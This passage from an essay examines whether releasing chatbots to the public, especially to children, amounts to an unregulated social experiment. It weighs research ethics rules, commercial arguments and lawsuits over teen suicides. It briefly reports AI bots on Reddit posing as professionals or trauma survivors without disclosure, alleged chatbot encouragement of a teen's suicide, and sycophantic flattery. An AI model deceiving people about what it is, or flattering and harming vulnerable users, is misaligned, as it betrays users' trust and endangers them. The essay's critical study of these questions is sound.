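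The claim that tests cannot reveal everything is especially plausible for chatbots. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, points out that a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) may cover only the abilities its designers already know about. A test of "fairness" or "safety" may not actually measure those qualities. Even a sound laboratory result may not hold when a teenager uses the chatbot at home late at night. Larger models sometimes do things that smaller ones could not, though researchers disagree about whether these abilities appear as suddenly as they seem to. Mollen nonetheless sets aside the general idea of technology as a social experiment and writes about the narrower practice of testing AI in everyday settings.

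### Why he rejects individual consent

Martin and Schinzinger made informed consent the main test of an acceptable experiment. Van de Poel rejects this test for two main reasons. First, if everyone affected must agree, any one person can block a technology, however much good it would do for others. Many technological risks are collective, so the people who object can't be exempted. For example, a nuclear plant can't expose one household to the risk of a meltdown without also exposing its neighbors. Second, consent must be informed, and the necessary information about an experimental technology may not exist, whereas researchers in a drug trial usually know at least what the possible side effects are.

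Martin and Schinzinger had suggested that where engineers can't find each affected person, a group with similar interests and exposure could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would still give each member a veto. A majority vote may be fair, but it is hard to call it informed consent.

The argument about vetoes doesn't carry over well to chatbots. Van de Poel himself notes that some technological risks, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen, fall mainly on individuals. Many of the harms that critics fear from chatbots also fall mainly on individuals. A child who becomes dependent on a companion app usually has an account, so the company can ask for consent, even if it must work out who the parents are. One family's refusal doesn't stop other families from signing up.

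Missing information is a more serious problem. Nobody knows how five years of daily conversation with a chatbot will affect a 12-year-old, but a company can tell parents that nobody knows. The 1954 polio trial showed that people can agree to take an unknown risk if nobody hides the uncertainty from them.

Chatbots have collective effects too, and here van de Poel's argument is stronger. If most of a class writes essays with a chatbot, the teacher may change the assignments for everyone, including the pupil whose parents said no. The secret study of AI bots on Reddit is another example. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the bots' comments, reports that people on the forum complained about more than the lack of consent. The bots had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed automation, and some had posed as professionals or as people with traumatic pasts. Even if each person who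 replied to a bot had consented, everyone else on the forum would have had reason to wonder who was real. A company can reasonably ask for individual consent, or a parent's permission, to the risks a user runs, but it needs some other form of approval for effects on people who never use the product.

### The sixteen conditions

Van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions in place of consent. He took the requirements in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule's criteria for approving research, sorted them under four principles of medical ethics, and adapted them to cases with no single experimenter and no list of subjects.

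| Principle | Conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits<br>2. Monitoring of data and risks, with attention to privacy<br>3. Ability and willingness to change or stop the experiment<br>4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible<br>5. Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more<br>6. A flexible set-up that does not lock society in<br>7. No experiments that undermine resilience |
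| Beneficence (doing good) | 8. A reasonable expectation of social benefit<br>9. Clear responsibility for running, monitoring, changing and stopping the experiment |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Information for the subjects<br>11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies<br>12. Influence for the subjects over the experiment<br>13. Freedom for the subjects to withdraw |
| Justice | 14. Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable subjects<br>15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits<br>16. Reversal of harm or, if that is impossible, compensation |

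Each condition must be met unless a moral reason outweighs it, and van de Poel does not want the table used as a checklist. Some conditions are weaker than the medical rules they are based on. A review board must weigh benefits against risks before it approves a risky drug trial in children, but condition 8 requires only a reasonable expectation of benefit, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to do that weighing.

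The demand for deliberate scaling up comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to try changes on a limited part of society and learn from their errors. If a small release goes wrong, it hurts fewer people. It also lets researchers compare users with people who don't have the technology, which becomes difficult once a chatbot is in nearly every classroom. But small trials miss rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has less than a one-in-ten chance of including a single case. A developer therefore needs to expand a release in several steps and keep watching for harm after each one.

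Being able to close an app doesn't always give people the freedom to withdraw. Mollen asks how people can withdraw from an AI system at work or in a government office, and a pupil whose teacher sets chatbot exercises has the same difficulty. Lonely teenagers may also find it hard to leave an AI companion they rely on. By the time a user closes an account, the company may already have trained a model on their conversations. In the doctoral dissertation *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen concludes that researchers who test technology in everyday settings often could not uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely altering what they do. When the technology is tested on children, researchers may have good reason to make those changes.

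Van de Poel wants approval by a democratically legitimate body to take the place of everyone's individual consent, but he doesn't say which body should decide. A parliament or an elected school board might qualify, but a company's own safety committee presumably would not. No legislature approved ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in 2022, and not banning a product isn't the same as approving it. Van de Poel also worries that a majority could approve an experiment that mostly burdens a minority, and he relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice to prevent this. Children need those protections more than most people because they can't vote for the body that gives approval.

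The condition on vulnerable people is looser than it first appears, because the organisers need only exclude them, give them extra protection or make sure that they particularly benefit. A company could argue that its companion app needs no added safeguards for lonely teenagers because they gain the most from it. For a risky study with children, section 405 of the US rules would also require a review board to compare the app with the available alternatives. Mollen also points out that researchers who don't know exactly who their subjects are can't easily exclude or protect the vulnerable ones.

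### The charge against generative AI

In 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller applied the rules of human research to OpenAI. An academic needs a review board's approval to study the behaviour of even ten people, but OpenAI was collecting detailed personal data from over 100 million without such oversight. Miller argued that OpenAI aimed to produce generalizable knowledge, some of it in the form of a model's parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. He said an honest consent form would warn users that their data might help build systems that make their jobs obsolete, produce tailored propaganda or threaten the human species.

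Miller also suggested that OpenAI might be violating federal rules if it had ever received federal research money. That claim is too broad, because the rules apply to the research the money supports and do not automatically cover the recipient's other activities.

Although Miller and van de Poel reach similar conclusions, they object to different things. Miller objects to what the company learns from its users, and could make the same complaint about a chatbot whose effects were perfectly predictable. Van de Poel objects to the uncertainty about the effects, and his argument would apply even if the company collected no data. Both objections apply to most chatbot releases. But when people download a model and run it on their own computers, van de Poel's may be the only one that applies, because the effects on them are just as uncertain but the developer may learn nothing from them.

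In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, a 2024 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Linnet Taylor sees chatbots as part of an older practice in which software companies keep their products permanently unfinished, in "continual beta", and watch people use them. Taylor also describes tests of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and families who receive free housing in return for living inside a permanent marketing experiment. She calls generative AI an extreme case because no formal mechanism requires anyone to consider the potential harms. She argues that much current regulation leaves individuals responsible for their own safety in an experiment that others are running on them.

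Taylor wants regulators to widen the definition of experimentation to include testing that relies on data and digital products. Her evidence about generative AI is fairly weak, because it consists mainly of students cheating in exams and lawyers citing nonexistent cases, and many technologies disrupt schools and professions. The refugee camps support her argument better, because people who depend on aid cannot easily refuse a test.

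Mary L. Gray, who works in academia and at an industry research centre, made a related case in the same magazine in May 2024. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, she writes that anyone using an AI tool may be "a sort of lab rat", and that even people who don't use one have probably contributed data without being asked. Gray would keep the Belmont principles but thinks they focus too much on the individual participant, because researchers who model a group's behaviour can harm members who never contributed anything.

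Gray's example of good practice is ASL Citizen, a project that collected about 84,000 videos of 2,700 signs in American Sign Language. The signers gave informed consent and could withdraw their videos at any time, and researchers who sign helped run the project. So AI developers can get informed consent when they build a dataset with a known community. Getting it from hundreds of millions of users would be harder, although companies already get each of them to accept terms of use.

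More recent work keeps the ethical complaint but doubts that the old rules can address it. *How Far Did They Go?* argues that rules built around individual consent can miss harm to an online community as a group. Mollen worries that a gap between the rules for universities and those for companies lets scientists leave the awkward part of a study to a commercial partner. Mollen also notes that the European Union's AI Act requires informed consent and extra protection for vulnerable people, among other conditions, when high-risk AI is tested in everyday settings outside special supervised programmes. Most general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, but the comparison still supports the critics. Lawmakers thought consent appropriate for a limited test, yet a company can release a product to far more people without having to ask them in the same way.

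### Is every new product an experiment?

An obvious objection to this view is that it covers so much that calling a release an experiment is no longer much of a criticism. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a blog essay on van de Poel's framework, describes the spread of smartphones as one of the biggest social experiments in history, and contrasts the iPhone's launch with the decade of trials we would expect for a new cancer drug. The Expert Group on Science and Governance went further, accepting that laboratory tests can't fully anticipate how people will use even a hammer or a paper clip. This view would therefore count their release as an experiment too.

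Krohn and Weyer saw this danger and said it would be "too extensive" to call virtually every social change experimental. They required a theoretical design with hypotheses, a situation in which someone can vary the conditions and observe the effects, and an organised research process, though different people may supply each of these. A chatbot release can meet this narrower definition better than some of their own examples, because a single developer can make predictions about a model, change it and study how people respond, though a developer may not do all of this for a given release.

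Van de Poel instead thinks that whether introducing a technology is an experiment depends on how much experience people have with it. Building another bridge to a known design is not an experiment, but introducing Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in computer, surely was. He admits there is no sharp boundary, and the amount of experience needed depends on the effect in question. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know a great deal about running reactors but very little about storing waste safely for 10,000 years. By the same reasoning, a chatbot may no longer be very experimental as a homework aid but still be highly experimental as a child's confidant.

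This reply deals with the paper clip but makes the charge of experimentation less decisive. If a release can be slightly or highly experimental, we can't tell from the label alone how much the company owes its users. In *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), the philosopher Martin Peterson criticises three possible motivations for using the label at all. In an earlier exchange, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), van de Poel answered Peterson's complaint that the approach replaces the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable. The sixteen conditions suggest a possible reason to replace that question. On launch day, people may not know whether a technology is acceptable, but they can check whether the launch is small, monitored and reversible.

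Another Delft philosopher, Peter Kroes, denies in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015) that these releases are experiments in the scientific sense. A scientist stands outside the system under study and controls it. When a technology depends on operators, institutions and laws as well as hardware, it is hard to find anyone outside the system. This objection is good against calling nuclear power an experiment but weaker for chatbots. A developer can change a model for millions of people overnight and measure what they do next. The developer can't control how parents and teachers respond, but drug trials are experiments even though researchers don't control patients' home lives.

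### Whether updates reset the experience

Kroes also argues that the system under study has to remain the same kind of system throughout an experiment. If the experimenter changes it into another kind, the original experiment is over and any further study is a new one. This may cause more trouble for chatbot companies, because they revise their models frequently. If every revision starts a new experiment, a chatbot might never become less experimental, no matter how many people have used it.

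That conclusion is too strong, because some experience carries over from one release to the next. A teacher who has learned to spot essays written by one model will know something about spotting the next one's. Parents may learn that their children confide in chatbots, and this probably remains true after an update. But an update can change how warmly a model flatters a user, or how it answers a suicidal teenager late in a long conversation, and earlier experience may be a poor guide to such changes. Krohn and Weyer similarly treat the early operation of the Boeing 737-400, a new version of a familiar airliner, as an implicit experiment. One of these planes crashed in January 1989 after an engine caught fire and the crew shut down the other engine.

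Slow effects are the hardest to study. Suppose a company replaces its main model every six months. A child who starts at 13 will have used ten models by 18, so nobody can observe the effect of using any one of them for five years. Researchers could still study features that all ten models share, such as constant availability, if the company records which version each child used and what changed between versions.

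Van de Poel wants companies to change a technology when they find harm, but he also wants society to learn from experience, which is harder when the technology keeps changing. A company should not leave a dangerous model in place to make it easier to study. But many updates have nothing to do with safety, and a company could make those less often for children.

Mollen doubts that monitoring will lead to repairs, because developers can't redesign a language model in response to one bad outcome as they might redesign a toaster. This seems too pessimistic about developers, who can retrain a model, add filters or go back to an earlier version, even if they can't be sure the fix will work everywhere. But the doubt is fair when applied to a school that only pays for access. If its teachers notice that a chatbot is harming pupils, they can stop using it but can't repair it, and the developer may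 replace the model before they work out what went wrong.

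## The view that a product release is commerce, not research

The opposing view is that a company releasing a chatbot is selling a product, however much it learns from its customers afterwards. Its supporters can accept nearly everything van de Poel says about uncertainty, but they deny that uncertainty turns a customer into a research subject. They also argue that the law already deals with products that hurt people.

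### What the definition of research leaves out

Their legal argument relies on the Common Rule's definition of research. The definition in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) has three parts that a release might not meet: "systematic investigation", "designed to" and "generalizable knowledge".

HHS's *Lesson 2*, part of the department's training for researchers, says that a systematic investigation would probably have a hypothesis, a research question and a plan for collecting and analysing data. A company that puts a new model on sale and waits for complaints has none of these, so this part of the definition excludes a plain launch. It does not exclude an A/B test, such as a planned comparison of how long teenagers chat with two versions, which has all three.

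The word "designed" makes purpose matter. A supermarket learns what its customers eat, but its purpose is to sell food, not to study nutrition. An AI company may likewise learn how lonely people talk at night, even though it launched its chatbot to win customers. This is a good argument about the launch as a whole, but it is weaker for the tests a company runs afterwards, because under the regulation a programme set up to provide a service can include research.

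The defence therefore depends mostly on the phrase "generalizable knowledge". A company that finds out which of two greetings its users prefer has learned something about its product but very little about people. But the phrase is unclear. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces it to the National Commission, which invented it to separate research from what a doctor learns about one patient. The commissioners hardly debated what it meant, and according to Beauchamp and Saghai, neither regulators nor bioethicists had analysed it carefully since.

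Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* quotes a clearer test that HHS proposed for its health-privacy rule but dropped from the final version. Under that test, knowledge about health was generalizable if it could be applied to people outside the population an organisation served. This would have helped a small company studying its customers to improve its product. It is a poor fit for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, because a finding about that many people is close to a finding about people in general. Developers can also apply what they learn from one model's users to later models that other people will use.

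A company can't avoid the definition of research just by keeping its results secret. According to HHS's training course, publication doesn't determine whether work is research, since much published work isn't research under the definition and some research is never published.

Some research also involves no human subjects in the legal sense. Under HHS guidance on quality improvement, this is the case when investigators can't readily identify the people behind the data and did not collect it by dealing with them for the study. A company could therefore strip the names from old conversations and analyse them without studying human subjects, provided nobody could easily work out who had written them. But if it changes the chatbot's replies to see how people react, and the test is research, then the test does involve human subjects, because changing someone's environment for research is an intervention.

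### Research, accepted practice and quality improvement

The most helpful text for this view is probably the Belmont Report's statement that a procedure being "experimental", in the sense of new or untested, "does not automatically place it in the category of research". A doctor who tries an unusual treatment to help one patient is still practising medicine. This distinction seems to answer the claim that every uncertain release is an experiment that needs a researcher's safeguards.

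The next sentence of the Belmont Report is less helpful to this view, because the Commission wanted doctors to do formal research on radically new procedures at an early stage, to find out whether they were safe and effective. It also wanted a committee to review any activity that contained an element of research. In a footnote, the Commission said it was making no policy on "social experimentation" and thought a successor body should take up the problem. The Belmont Report does not settle the question of chatbots for either side.

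A release doesn't fit the Commission's idea of practice either. Practice, for the most part, means doing something solely for the good of a particular patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success, but a company releases a chatbot for its investors as well as its users. The commerce view therefore needs another category, for activities that are neither research nor professional care. Such activities surely exist, and selling bicycles is one, but the Commission did not work out what protection the people involved in them deserve.

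In their history of the boundary between research and practice, Beauchamp and Saghai describe 1973 Senate hearings at which the psychiatrist Jay Katz warned of a growing trend to label certain studies as therapy so that they escaped the guidelines on experiments. When the Commission took up the problem, Stephen Toulmin, a staff member, suspected that Congress had simply assumed that research was riskier than ordinary practice. He and others thought that an innovative treatment might be riskier than a well-designed study. The commissioners came to believe that medical practice needed better oversight, but they had no authority over it. Commissioner Robert Cooke said that a law covering medical practice would never have got out of committee.

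The Commission left practice outside the review system partly for political reasons, and it did not find that unreviewed innovation was safe. Someone can cite the Belmont Report to argue that a release isn't research, but not to argue that it needs no review.

HHS guidance on quality improvement looks more useful to companies. It says that most efforts to improve the quality of care are not research and need neither a review board nor the patients' consent. In one example that sounds like a software update, a group of hospitals adopts a procedure to reduce prescription errors and then checks its records to see whether errors have fallen. The University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* suggests that the same reasoning can apply beyond health care, for instance in education.

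But the hospitals in this example adopted a procedure already known to reduce errors, and HHS's other examples of this kind also involve established practices. HHS contrasts them with a project that introduces an untested clinical intervention, partly to gather scientific evidence of how well it works. Such a project may be research even if it also improves care. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* lists further signs of research, including randomisation, a fixed protocol and more than minimal risk.

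If a company discovers that its chatbot gives suicidal teenagers a disconnected phone number and corrects the number, its work is like the hospitals' project. But suppose the company then writes two crisis messages, randomly assigns teenagers to one of them, and measures which group talks less about self-harm. If a hospital did this with federal money, a review board would probably call it research. The company may have an excellent reason to run the test, but saying that it is only improving its product is not a full answer.

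The distinction between research and ordinary care has also become less clear in hospitals. *The Belmont Report and Innovative Clinical Research* (2020) describes health systems that constantly analyse patients' data to standardise care and make it more efficient. This analysis doesn't count as research, yet it poses many of the same risks and conflicts of loyalty.

### Whom the federal rules bind

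In the United States, this dispute about definitions usually makes no legal difference to an AI company, because the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Many universities and hospitals choose to apply the rule to all their research, whoever funds it, but a company developing a chatbot with its investors' money normally hasn't made that commitment.

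Congress could change this. In *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the Congressional Research Service says legislators may want to consider whether the rule should apply when developers reuse identifiable private information to build AI. That would cover the reuse of data but not the chatbot's effects on the person using it.

Defenders of the present arrangement can say that the government may attach conditions to its own grants without imposing them on everybody. That explains why the rules cover what they do, but it's a weak moral argument, because a child's risk doesn't depend on who paid for the test.

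A better argument is that researchers ask people to accept burdens for the benefit of others. The boys at Fernald gained nothing from absorbing radioactive calcium, so the scientists needed a kind of permission that a shopkeeper doesn't need. On this account, research ethics protects people from being used, so it doesn't cover someone who opens a chatbot for help with algebra, because they are using the product for their own ends.

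This distinction seems right for most of what chatbots do. It fails when a company gives some users a version it expects to be no better for them, in order to learn something that will help later customers or its own revenue. Those users came for help with algebra too, but during the test they are also serving someone else's purpose.

### The case for releasing first

One argument for this view, independent of legal definitions, is that adults may buy new things whose long-term effects nobody knows, and parents make such choices for their children all the time. Requiring a committee to approve every new product would delay good products as well as bad ones, and nobody would see the harm from the delay. The history of medicine offers some support, because drug companies left children out of trials and doctors then spent decades guessing at children's doses.

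OpenAI also defends releasing models on safety grounds. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said that even extensive testing couldn't predict all the ways people would use or abuse its models, so learning from real use was essential to making them safer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had made a broader argument that February in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that releasing weaker systems first limits the damage from mistakes and gives the public and governments time to understand the technology and write rules for it. The alternative, in his view, is to develop much more powerful systems in private and then release them into a world with no experience of them.

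This argument is serious, and van de Poel would accept much of it, since he too wants society to learn from gradual introduction. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a release is only commerce. Bicycle makers don't usually say they must sell their products to find out whether they are safe. The argument also gives little guidance on who should be included early on. Society could get used to AI through adult users while children waited for evidence from each stage. The first release of ChatGPT also wasn't especially gradual, since it had an estimated 100 million users about two months later.

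The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues against heavy regulation of children's chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026). ITIF counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and argues that many repeat the mistakes of social media regulation. It stresses that children would lose a source of help that is available at any hour, while shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. Some children also have questions about their health or sexuality that they feel unsafe asking at home.

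ITIF also expects bans to work poorly. To keep children out, a company would have to check the age of every adult, and children often find ways around these checks. A general duty to prevent "harm" would be so vague that companies might block useful conversations about suicide or eating disorders to avoid being sued. ITIF rejects the comparison with tobacco because every cigarette contains the same dangerous substances, whereas chatbots differ greatly from one another.

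These are good objections to bans and badly written duties, but they are a weaker defence of releasing products before studying their effects. ITIF says that the effects of AI companions remain under-researched and wants Congress to fund studies, but it treats the lack of evidence mainly as a reason for legislators to wait. It could also be a reason for companies to wait. ITIF also says that most people ignore warning labels and that children don't always understand them. If so, families may know very little about the chatbots they choose.

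ITIF's weakest argument concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users and agree with them. ITIF cites a study in *Science* which found that people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and treats this as a reason not to ban the trait. But the finding is close to what critics fear, because it suggests that we can't rely on customers to stop using a product that is bad for them.

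ITIF does support some safeguards, including parental controls, procedures for conversations about suicide, and a setting on children's devices that identifies the user to apps as a minor. It also praises a Utah law under which licensed therapists help develop mental health chatbots and testing is meant to ensure that the output poses no greater risk than therapy with a human. ITIF therefore accepts that at least some chatbots should meet a safety standard before release.

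Ordinary commerce can also require outside safety testing. Under a 2008 law, American toy manufacturers must have an outside laboratory test children's toys for hazards such as lead before selling them, and selling those toys is still considered commerce rather than research. Even if releasing a chatbot is commerce, it doesn't follow that companies should be free to release one to children without outside testing.

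### When lawsuits work better than prior approval

Many people on this side would still rather have courts punish harm than have regulators approve products in advance. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that they save money because courts act only after harm occurs. He argued that advance rules work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape being sued for it.

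Chatbots fit both halves of this analysis. A developer can see how people use its model, and a regulator would struggle to keep up with frequent updates. The largest companies can also pay substantial damages. But many of the suspected harms would never lead to a lawsuit. A child who learns to write a little worse, or who makes fewer friends, may not know that a chatbot contributed, and if it did, the family would find that almost impossible to prove.

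Liability law also deals poorly with unknown dangers. California, for example, holds a manufacturer responsible for failing to warn of risks that were known or scientifically knowable when it distributed the product. This is the closest product law comes to a duty to inform a research subject. But it does little for the first people harmed by a risk nobody could have known about, who are the people van de Poel worries about most.

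### Where the law treats product testing as research

The law already rejects a sharp division between commerce and research in some areas, most clearly in medical devices. Marshall University tells its researchers that the FDA has its own definition of research, which covers experiments involving a "test article", such as a new device, and one or more people. The definition doesn't mention generalizable knowledge, and it applies to for-profit companies. A company testing a new insulin pump on patients generally needs a review board's approval and the patients' informed consent. If the pump poses a significant risk, the study also needs FDA approval.

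Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, while a general-purpose assistant usually isn't, even if a depressed 15-year-old talks to both in the same way. The developer's description of the product can therefore determine whether users get the protections given to research subjects.

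Maryland's 2002 statute, passed after the lead-paint case, extends the federal rules to research regardless of who pays for it. The attorney general can ask a court to stop a violation. But a company can still argue that its work doesn't meet the federal definition of research.

In 2014, James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry wrote to the state's attorney general arguing that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had violated the statute by experimenting on people in Maryland without proper consent or review. Facebook had altered the emotional content of users' news feeds and published the results in a scientific journal. The attorney general brought no case, so no court ruled on the argument. It was strongest where the company had presented its results to other scientists as a finding about human behaviour. It would be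 harder to make against a company that ran the same test and kept the results private, even though the risk to users would be the same.

Mollen mentions the EU AI Act's rules on testing high-risk AI in everyday settings, which set more detailed duties. Under Article 60, the company must get a national authority to approve its test plan, though in most cases it may go ahead if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The test may last six months and may be extended once by another six. The company must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

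Article 61 requires informed consent before the test begins, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. Participants must be told the test's purpose, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to withdraw. They can leave without giving a reason, and they must receive a copy of the consent record.

Article 60 originally applied to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software that decides school admissions or evaluates pupils' learning. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to high-risk AI under certain product-safety laws, including those on toys and medical devices, as part of the amendments that became law in 2026. The fact that children talk to a general-purpose chatbot does not by itself put it in either group. The articles also cover only tests done before a product goes on the market.

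European legislators drew their line at the point of sale, roughly where the commerce view would. But the consent rules show that they did not think it absurd to give people who help test a commercial AI product some of the rights of research subjects.

### What the lawsuits have achieved

Liability can replace prior approval only if courts can hold chatbot companies responsible. In an early test, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion app, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) mentioned that ruling in its report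 on the first similar case against OpenAI.

Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. By then Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s, under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and legislators. Liability probably helped make the product safer for children, but the change came roughly 21 months after Sewell's death.

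In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT isolated their 16-year-old son, Adam, from his family and became his suicide coach. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* page on the case lists ordinary product-law claims, including defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and unfair competition. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI responded that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having suicidal thoughts for years before he began using it.

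Whether or not that defence succeeds, it shows why lawsuits are a poor way to find out how chatbots affect vulnerable people. When someone was already at risk, the company can point to the earlier danger as the cause. A jury deciding what caused one death can't easily discover whether a chatbot slightly raises the risk across millions of users. That would take the kind of systematic study that, under the commerce view, nobody is obliged to carry out.

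*Raine* has since become part of a much larger proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had coordinated 13 cases so that they could share evidence and legal rulings. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes one of the newer plaintiffs, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died. The family lives in Lebanon and has had to seek a remedy in California. The families could win damages, and California's unfair-competition law also allows a court to order a company to change its practices.

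State governments have also begun to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims in parallel (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

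The eight suits mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of rushing from one model to the next with too little safety testing. If they win, they can generally obtain financial penalties and court orders. But a claim of deception depends on what the company said. A company that admitted it did not know how its chatbot would affect children might be harder to sue for deception, even if it exposed children to the same risk.

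Of these efforts, the one that has got furthest is a New Mexico case mainly about social media. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its services. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million. *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026) reported that this money is for a programme to address the youth mental health crisis, and that the order rests on public nuisance law. Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution.

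ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the order also limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, restricts Meta's AI chatbots and requires warnings, all under the court's supervision. This is the best evidence that courts can do more than compensate people for past harm, since the judge in effect wrote safety rules for a product.

But these rules apply only to one company in one state. Meta had no deadline for introducing them and said it would appeal. The two sums total $942 million, or roughly six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion. Biedscheid also did not restrict features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which critics consider among the most harmful, because Meta's competitors use them too and he thought restricting only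 Meta would harm it. A legislature or regulator could have applied the same rule to all of these companies.

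## The view that protection should follow risk, not the label of research

In 2013 the bioethicists Nancy Kass and Ruth Faden, with four colleagues, argued that the line between research and treatment is a poor guide to who needs protection. They found little evidence for the common assumption that research is riskier than ordinary care. Several reviews had concluded that patients in clinical trials do no worse than patients outside them. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had also estimated that more than half of the treatments in use lacked adequate evidence that they worked.

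One of their examples is a breast cancer treatment that combined high doses of chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant. Early results looked promising, and about 40,000 women received it, while only about 1,000 joined the trial testing it. The trial found that it worked no better than standard treatment and caused a good deal of illness. Under the rules, only the women in the trial had the protection of a review board, even though those treated outside it took much the same risk and doctors learned far less from their outcomes.

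The rules can also require too much oversight. A hospital that studies whether computer reminders reduce prescription errors may need a board's approval, even though the study changes little for patients and may well make them safer. Kass and Faden thought such requirements discourage hospitals from checking whether their usual methods work. They wanted oversight to match the risks and burdens people face in both research and ordinary care.

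For chatbots, this view makes the dispute over what counts as research much less important. A companion app could need outside scrutiny, and a comparison of two button colours almost none, regardless of which counted as research.

But Bioethics Today's *Rethinking the Belmont Report* objects that focusing on tangible risk can obscure the main goal of research ethics, which is to prevent exploitation. The Fernald studies support this objection, because a committee that considered only danger might have approved them despite the deception. The risk view is more convincing if it counts deception and exploitation as wrongs in their own right.

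### The Facebook emotion study

The best-known dispute about a company's experiment on its users began in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University published the results of a test on 689,003 people. They wanted to know whether emotions spread through a social network when people only read each other's posts. Some researchers had suggested that reading about other people's happiness makes us feel worse.

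Facebook's News Feed normally left out many posts because users' friends wrote more than anyone could read. For one week, from 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook also left out some positive posts for some users and some negative posts for others. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. For comparison groups, Facebook left out a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find every post on their friends' own pages.

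The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words in every 10,000 they wrote. Seeing fewer negative posts had similarly small effects in the opposite direction. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The researchers pointed out that even an effect of 0.001 would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

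A tiny average effect can hide a larger effect on a few people. The researchers counted words and didn't ask anyone how they felt. The only condition they stated for including users was that they viewed Facebook in English, so we can't tell whether the week was harder for users with depression. Facebook accepted users from the age of 13, and the researchers mentioned no higher minimum age, so some participants may have been children.

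Guillory and Hancock had helped design the study, but Cornell's review board decided that it fell outside the university's programme for protecting human subjects because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. The three researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts.

Many people were outraged, and in July the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded with *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but expressed concern that it might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

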